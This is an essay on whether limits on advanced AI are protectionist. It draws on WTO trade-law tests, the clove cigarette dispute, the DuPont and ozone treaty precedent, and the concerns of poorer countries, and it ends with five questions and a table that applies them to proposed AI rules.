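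The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that a more capable system does not automatically gain more power, because institutions decide what it may control, and that AI would change society slowly enough for people to adapt. They preferred resilience, such as better-defended software, to limits on who may have advanced models. They thought such limits would concentrate AI in a few companies and make society more fragile. They had argued earlier that estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy.

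That last objection is a serious problem for p × L. If L is every human life, even an invented p of one in a million produces an enormous expected loss, and an advocate can justify any limit by assuming a bigger disaster. Policymakers can reduce this problem by asking how large p would have to be to justify a limit. In the company example, delay is worthwhile if the early release adds more than a 0.05% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. A sceptic who is confident that the true figure is one in a million should oppose the delay, but one who only thinks that nobody knows the figure has no basis for being confident that it is that low.

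The sceptics are right that the evidence from 2026 is mostly about hacking, and that it shows much more about what models can do than about how likely a catastrophe is. But their optimism about adaptation looks less justified than it did in 2025. AISI saw models advance from a poorly defended network to a hardened one in only eight months, and many hospitals take longer than that to replace old software. The chance of a catastrophe cannot be quantified on present evidence, but it is high enough that governments should not ignore it.

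### The stake of poorer countries

Some researchers from poorer countries disagree with ladder critics, who often assume that those countries would lose from limits on advanced AI. In a 2024 paper published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Abungu and colleagues argue that weak institutions and frequent armed conflict leave much of the Global South more exposed to AI's risks than the countries that build the models. They expect highly capable AI to make wars deadlier and authoritarian governments harder to remove, and they list human extinction as a possible result of misalignment.

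A country can do little about these dangers with its own laws. If it blocks a dangerous service, people can still reach the service through a virtual private network, and the data centres that run it may be abroad. Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had yet investigated the use of AI in its society. They therefore want these countries to form coalitions and press the leading companies and Western governments while the technology is still under development. A limit on a lab in California gives such a country protection that it can't provide for itself.

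Abungu also coordinates the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety. In the 2023 paper, Abungu and colleagues argue that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could affect the outcome because they may host the data centres that train powerful models, and their developers can modify open ones. These countries have also shaped earlier treaties, for instance by insisting that public health should come before drug patents. None of these researchers speaks for a government, and Abungu has been affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but their work shows that people outside rich countries also worry about catastrophe.

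A single attack can do great damage to a small country. Ransomware struck more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica in 2022 and cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP, according to *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025). The same share of American GDP would be about $700 billion.

Wiaterek and colleagues, writing for Brookings, also argue that safety helps people adopt new technology. Their main example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service, which they say spread widely because users trusted its security and the institutions behind it. That case supports safeguards more than approval before release, since Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start in 2007 without a banking licence, provided customers' money stayed in a trust account. Their other example is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost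 more than $2 billion and never operated. They blame neglect of local risks, but someone who wanted the electricity could blame excessive fear after Chernobyl.

The main objection is that people in poorer countries have more urgent problems. A Brookings essay on African AI safety research cites a survey of data scientists who use Zindi, an African competition platform. Only 1% had their own advanced chips and 4% paid to rent them, while the other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools. Only about half of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022. African funders of AI mostly support work on health, farming and education, and it would be strange to tell them they have chosen badly.

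A health ministry that has to choose between hiring nurses and funding a study of AI catastrophe should usually hire nurses. But California doesn't force that choice when it makes OpenAI pay for tests, because the money doesn't come from the ministry's budget. Limits on AI mainly hurt poorer countries by delaying their access to useful models. A village without a doctor may gain more from a good medical model than a London suburb does, and so lose more from each month of delay. Poorer countries may therefore have more to lose both from a disaster and from excessive limits, which is a strong reason to give them a say in setting the limits.

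### How much a real danger justifies

A real danger justifies a limit that fits it. The July incident is a good reason to require secure test environments and live monitoring of agents, but not to stop a Kenyan company from using a Chinese model to do its accounts. Evidence that a model could help an amateur start a pandemic would justify far stricter rules.

The danger also doesn't settle who should write the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI know the most about their own models, but they also have the most to gain from rules that suit them. Governments of countries with leading labs have a similar conflict of interest. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five states to keep nuclear weapons. Those states had good reason to fear the spread of the weapons, but they asked other countries to forgo them in return for little more than a promise to negotiate their own disarmament. India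 refused to sign, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became its foreign minister later that year, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

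## How to test whether a safety rule is protectionist

A government that bans foreign beef as unsafe may fear a disease, or it may only want to keep out imports. Trade lawyers have tried to tell these motives apart since the 1940s. The WTO lets its members restrict trade to protect health and safety, but only under conditions that a protectionist rule would usually fail to meet.

### Two tests from trade law

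The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers mandatory rules about product characteristics, such as how well a car's brakes must work. Under Article 2.2, such rules "shall not be more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective". The objectives it lists include national security and human health, and a government may pursue others.

Marceau and Trachtman's *WTO Law of Domestic Regulation of Goods* explains how judges apply this necessity test. Judges consider how much the rule contributes to its objective, how much it restricts trade, and how serious the consequences of failing to achieve the objective would be. They then usually compare the rule with alternatives that restrict trade less. An alternative counts only if the country could carry it out without prohibitive cost or serious technical difficulty.

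Suppose a country bans foreign hospital software to cut the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack on its hospitals from 10% to 2%. The ban achieves this but costs exporters $500 million a year. If a security test for all software, foreign and domestic, would also bring the chance down to 2% and cost exporters only $100 million, the ban fails. If the test would bring the chance down only to 4%, exporters can't insist on it, because each country may choose its own level of protection.

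The country that complains has to make the initial case that the rule is too restrictive. Critics of AI rules could usefully accept the same burden. Someone who calls a rule protectionist should be able to name a less restrictive one that would protect people equally well.

Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a country defend a measure that breaks another trade rule if, for example, the measure is "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". But its opening clause withdraws the defence if the country applies the measure in a way that discriminates unjustifiably between countries in the same position, or that amounts to "a disguised restriction on international trade". The WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions* traces the clause to 1946, when the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg complained that governments were misusing health exceptions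 for "indirect protection".

A Brazilian case shows why trade law needs both tests. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres because they wear out sooner than new ones, and mosquitoes that carry dengue breed in discarded tyres. In 2007 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban could be necessary for health. But Brazil had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc, whose retreaded tyres posed the same health risk. Brazil lost under the opening clause, partly because of this exemption.

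Governments often lose at either stage. Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of the WTO, counted seventeen cases in which the defence failed because the measure was not necessary for its aim or not closely enough related to it, and twelve in which the defence failed under the opening clause.

### Clove and menthol cigarettes

To reduce teenage smoking, the US Congress banned cigarettes with flavours such as strawberry, vanilla and clove in June 2009, but it exempted menthol. Clove cigarettes had 0.1% of the American market and nearly all came from Indonesia, while a quarter of American smokers used menthol cigarettes, most of them made in the United States (ASIL's *Cigarettes and Public Health at the WTO*). Indonesia challenged the ban at the WTO.

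The US ban on clove cigarettes passed the necessity test because a WTO panel found that Indonesia had not shown that it restricted trade more than necessary to reduce youth smoking. But the United States lost under Article 2.1 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which requires a country to treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic products. In *United States – Measures Affecting the Production and Sale of Clove Cigarettes* (2012), the Appellate Body reasoned that flavoured cigarettes appeal to young people because the flavour masks the harshness of the tobacco. Menthol does this too, so the reason for banning clove cigarettes applied equally to menthol ones, which the ban exempted.

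The United States defended exempting menthol cigarettes by arguing that a ban would send millions of smokers into withdrawal, burdening the health system, and that smugglers would supply them. The Appellate Body answered that these smokers were addicted to nicotine, which they could still get from ordinary cigarettes.

Indonesia also argued that the menthol exemption was a political compromise with the American tobacco industry. The Appellate Body didn't need to settle that, because it based its decision on how the law was designed and whom it affected. It added that the United States could still ban clove cigarettes if it treated similar products the same way.

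Indonesia gained little from its victory. The United States argued in 2014 that it had complied by studying menthol further and finding a legitimate reason to treat it differently, according to USTR's *Executive Summary of the Opening Statement of the United States of America* (2014). The two governments settled that October, and the ban on clove cigarettes stayed in place (Barnes Richardson's *US and Indonesia Clove Cigarette Dispute Settled*, 2014).

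Australia's law made no such exception. It required plain packaging for all tobacco products, wherever they came from, and the Appellate Body upheld it in 2020. According to the WTO's *Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging*, none of the alternatives proposed by the complaining countries would have restricted trade less. One was a higher tobacco tax, but a tax that reduced smoking by the same amount would also have reduced imports.

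### What carries over to AI

The method used in the clove case also works outside trade law. An analyst lists the products a rule excludes and the products it permits, then checks whether both pose the danger that is supposed to justify the exclusion.

Suppose Washington banned Kimi K3 because criminals could use it for hacking, while an American open-weight model with the same hacking scores stayed legal. K3 would be in the same position as the clove cigarette. If testers found a back door in K3 and none in the American model, that would be a legitimate reason to treat them differently. Comparing K3 with a closed model that has the same scores is harder, because the closed model's developer can cut off a criminal's access. A rule may therefore treat open and closed models differently, as long as the difference is in proportion to the danger each poses.

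The law itself is harder to apply to AI. The agreement on technical barriers covers goods, and a model that people use over the internet is more like a service. Still, the European Union notified the agreement's WTO committee of its draft AI Act in 2021, according to Locks (2023). Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, found that the Act's bans on certain AI systems could conflict with both that agreement and the WTO's agreement on services. But a government can defend its rules on national security grounds, as the United States surely would over Chinese AI. The WTO's Appellate Body has also been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of judges, so a government that loses a case can often leave it unresolved by appealing. Trade law doesn't help the moat critic, because a start-up in Texas can't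 use it to challenge an American law.

Judges in the tobacco cases also had decades of medical evidence, whereas the argument for limiting AI rests partly on forecasts. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that the precautionary principle, which lets a government act against a serious danger before the science is certain, could help protect states from trade claims over AI safety rules. Relying on the principle is reasonable when a rule covers every model of a dangerous kind, but a government could also use it to keep out a foreign model until someone proves the model safe. The principle can justify acting on weak evidence about how large a danger is, but not treating two equally worrying models differently.

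### DuPont and the ozone layer

A rule can also be justified even if it helps a leading company. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, paid for research but argued in the late 1970s and early 1980s that further regulation should wait for the results. In its 1986 position statement, DuPont explained that it had expected any damage to be gradual and the answers to come fairly soon.

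In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont publicly backed international limits the next year, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Its first version was to freeze CFC production, then cut consumption by 20% and a further 30% by mid-1999 (Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*).

DuPont still resisted abolishing CFCs. On March 4, 1988, its chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic" reductions. Eleven days later, a panel of scientists convened by NASA reported that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica. Before the end of the month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. According to Glas in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, the company soon committed to a complete phase-out by the turn of the century and urged governments to ratify the treaty faster.

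DuPont had a large commercial stake. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reports that it dominated a market worth $2.7 billion a year and was thought to lead in developing substitutes, although it faced strong competition from Japan and elsewhere. Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile account, quotes Mostafa Tolba, a former head of the UN Environment Programme, as saying that the chemical industry had supported the treaty because the patents on CFCs had expired and the new compounds would be more profitable. A phase-out would move buyers from a cheap product that any chemical company could make to expensive ones that few could make. Maxwell (1997) argues that DuPont's pursuit of its economic interests shaped the treaty, along with the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home.

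But DuPont did not get everything it wanted. In January 1990 it testified that bringing the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. Governments later chose an earlier date, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by the start of 1996. Falkner (2005) considers the 1987 agreement only a partial solution and credits the later revisions with making it effective. He finds that business, including the industries that used CFCs, played a key role in that phase too.

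Developing countries could fairly have made the ladder argument, since rich countries had used cheap CFCs for decades for refrigeration and air conditioning. The treaty gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals ten extra years to comply. In 1990 governments also agreed that rich countries would pay into a fund to cover the extra cost of converting factories in poorer ones. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion.

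Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. In January 2023 a UN-backed panel of scientists reported that countries had eliminated nearly 99% of the banned chemicals. It expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

DuPont's gain did not make the rule a bad one, because ultraviolet radiation is equally harmful whoever sells the refrigerant. Likewise, if Anthropic would gain from a testing law, that is a reason to read the law's details carefully, not evidence that the danger is imaginary. The details mattered in the ozone case because some of the replacements that DuPont and its competitors sold were hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that governments did not agree to phase down until 2016.

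One successful treaty can't show that rules backed by leading companies usually turn out well. Choosing it as evidence for that would repeat the mistake Irwin found in Chang's history of tariffs. The ozone case was also easier than AI because buyers could switch to a different refrigerant and still keep their food cold, while nobody has a substitute that can do everything the strongest AI models can without the danger.

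### Five questions for AI rules

The trade cases and the ozone treaty suggest five questions to ask about a limit on AI.

1. **Does the rule track danger rather than origin or business model?** The American flavour ban failed on this point.
2. **Does it bind its backers?** DuPont had to stop making CFCs too. A rule that binds its backers can still favour them, so a "yes" is only mildly reassuring, but a "no" is a serious warning.
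3. **Would a less restrictive rule do as well?** This is the necessity test, and it should cover harm to domestic start-ups as well as harm to foreign companies.
4. **Do independent people judge compliance?** Even an honest test can favour one company if officials run it unfairly. The agreement on technical barriers requires officials to test foreign products in no less favourable an order than domestic ones, to tell applicants how long a test should take, and to review complaints.
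5. **Do those who are held back keep access to the benefits?** The ozone fund helped poorer countries keep their refrigerators running. Trade law also requires governments to give exporters, especially those in developing countries, reasonable time to adapt. The United States broke that rule in the clove case by allowing three months when WTO members had agreed on at least six.

The table applies these questions to five rules, some of which are only proposals. The third question is reversed so that "yes" always counts in the rule's favour. A dagger (†) marks an answer on which informed people disagree.

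| Rule | Does it track danger? | Does it bind its backers? | Is it the mildest rule that would work? | Do independent people judge compliance? | Do those held back keep the benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law with a size threshold | Partly. Computation is a rough guide to danger, but revenue is not. | Yes. Anthropic endorsed California's law and has to obey it. | Yes.† Voluntary disclosure is milder, but a company can stop whenever it likes. | Partly. The state can enforce the law, but developers write their own safety plans. | Yes. Developers can still release any model. |
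| Approval before release | Yes, if the tests measure what people could do with the model.† | Yes. The leaders' strongest models would need approval first. | Unclear.† A power to block releases might do as well and cause less delay. | Yes, if the testers have no stake in the result.† | Partly. Older models stay available, but users wait for new ones. |
| Ban on Chinese open-weight models | No.† Equally dangerous American models would stay legal, though some officials fear back doors in Chinese ones. | No. American developers would give up nothing. | No. The same tests for all models would be milder and would catch more dangers. | No. A ban by origin requires no test. | Partly.† Users could switch to other open models, which may be weaker. |
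| Exclusion by nationality | No. American criminals could still use the model. | No. The US government would leave its own citizens' access alone. | No.† Vetting users would be milder, but officials may doubt that companies can do it well. | No. In June the commerce secretary could choose the exceptions himself. | Mostly no. Foreign defenders would lose the tool, though they would benefit from software that others repaired with it. |
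| Joint slowdown with continued chip controls | Partly.† The speed limit would apply to the strongest models, but the chip controls depend on the country. | Partly. Anthropic would slow down, but the chip controls don't restrict it. | Unclear.† Amodei thinks the controls are needed to keep China from taking the lead. | Partly. Outside evaluators could check the labs, but Washington alone would decide about chips. | Partly.† Existing models would stay available, but China would have less computing power to run or improve its own. |

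The disagreement about approval before release depends largely on whether anyone could undo a mistake. For many closed models, the power to intervene quickly after release may be enough. Approval is easier to defend for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. It is also easier to defend for any model that could help start a pandemic, because even a few days of access might be too long.

People who support a ban on Chinese open models can reply that origin is itself a danger, since the Chinese government could order a company to hide a back door in its model. That is a good reason to keep such models off military networks, but a weaker reason to stop an American shop from using one to write product descriptions. A downloaded model runs on the user's own computers and need not send anything to China.

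A rule that excludes by nationality does worst on the questions in the table, whichever government imposes it. If Chinese regulators adopted the limits on foreign access that they were reportedly discussing in July, China would be doing what its foreign ministry has accused other countries of doing.

A joint slowdown could improve its answers by borrowing part of the ozone treaty. The treaty's ten-year grace period did little harm because the exempt countries used few CFCs. But a grace period for AI models that could help start a pandemic would defeat the purpose of the limit, since even one such model would be too many. The treaty's fund is a better precedent. The countries that agreed to slow down could pay for poorer countries to use tested models in hospitals and schools, and give those countries' security teams early access to defensive tools.

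The answers should not be added up into a score, because a rule can be free of protectionism and still be too weak to work. The disclosure law does best in the table, but it may do the least to prevent a catastrophe, since a company can publish an excellent safety plan and still release a dangerous model.

A rule that does badly on several of these questions can still be right for a short time. If testers suspected a back door in a foreign model that hospitals were already using, a government might reasonably suspend it first and investigate afterwards. Article 2.3 of the agreement on technical barriers sensibly bars a government from keeping a rule once the reason for it has gone or a milder rule would be enough. If the testers found no back door, the government would have to lift the suspension, even if domestic developers were benefiting from the lack of competition.
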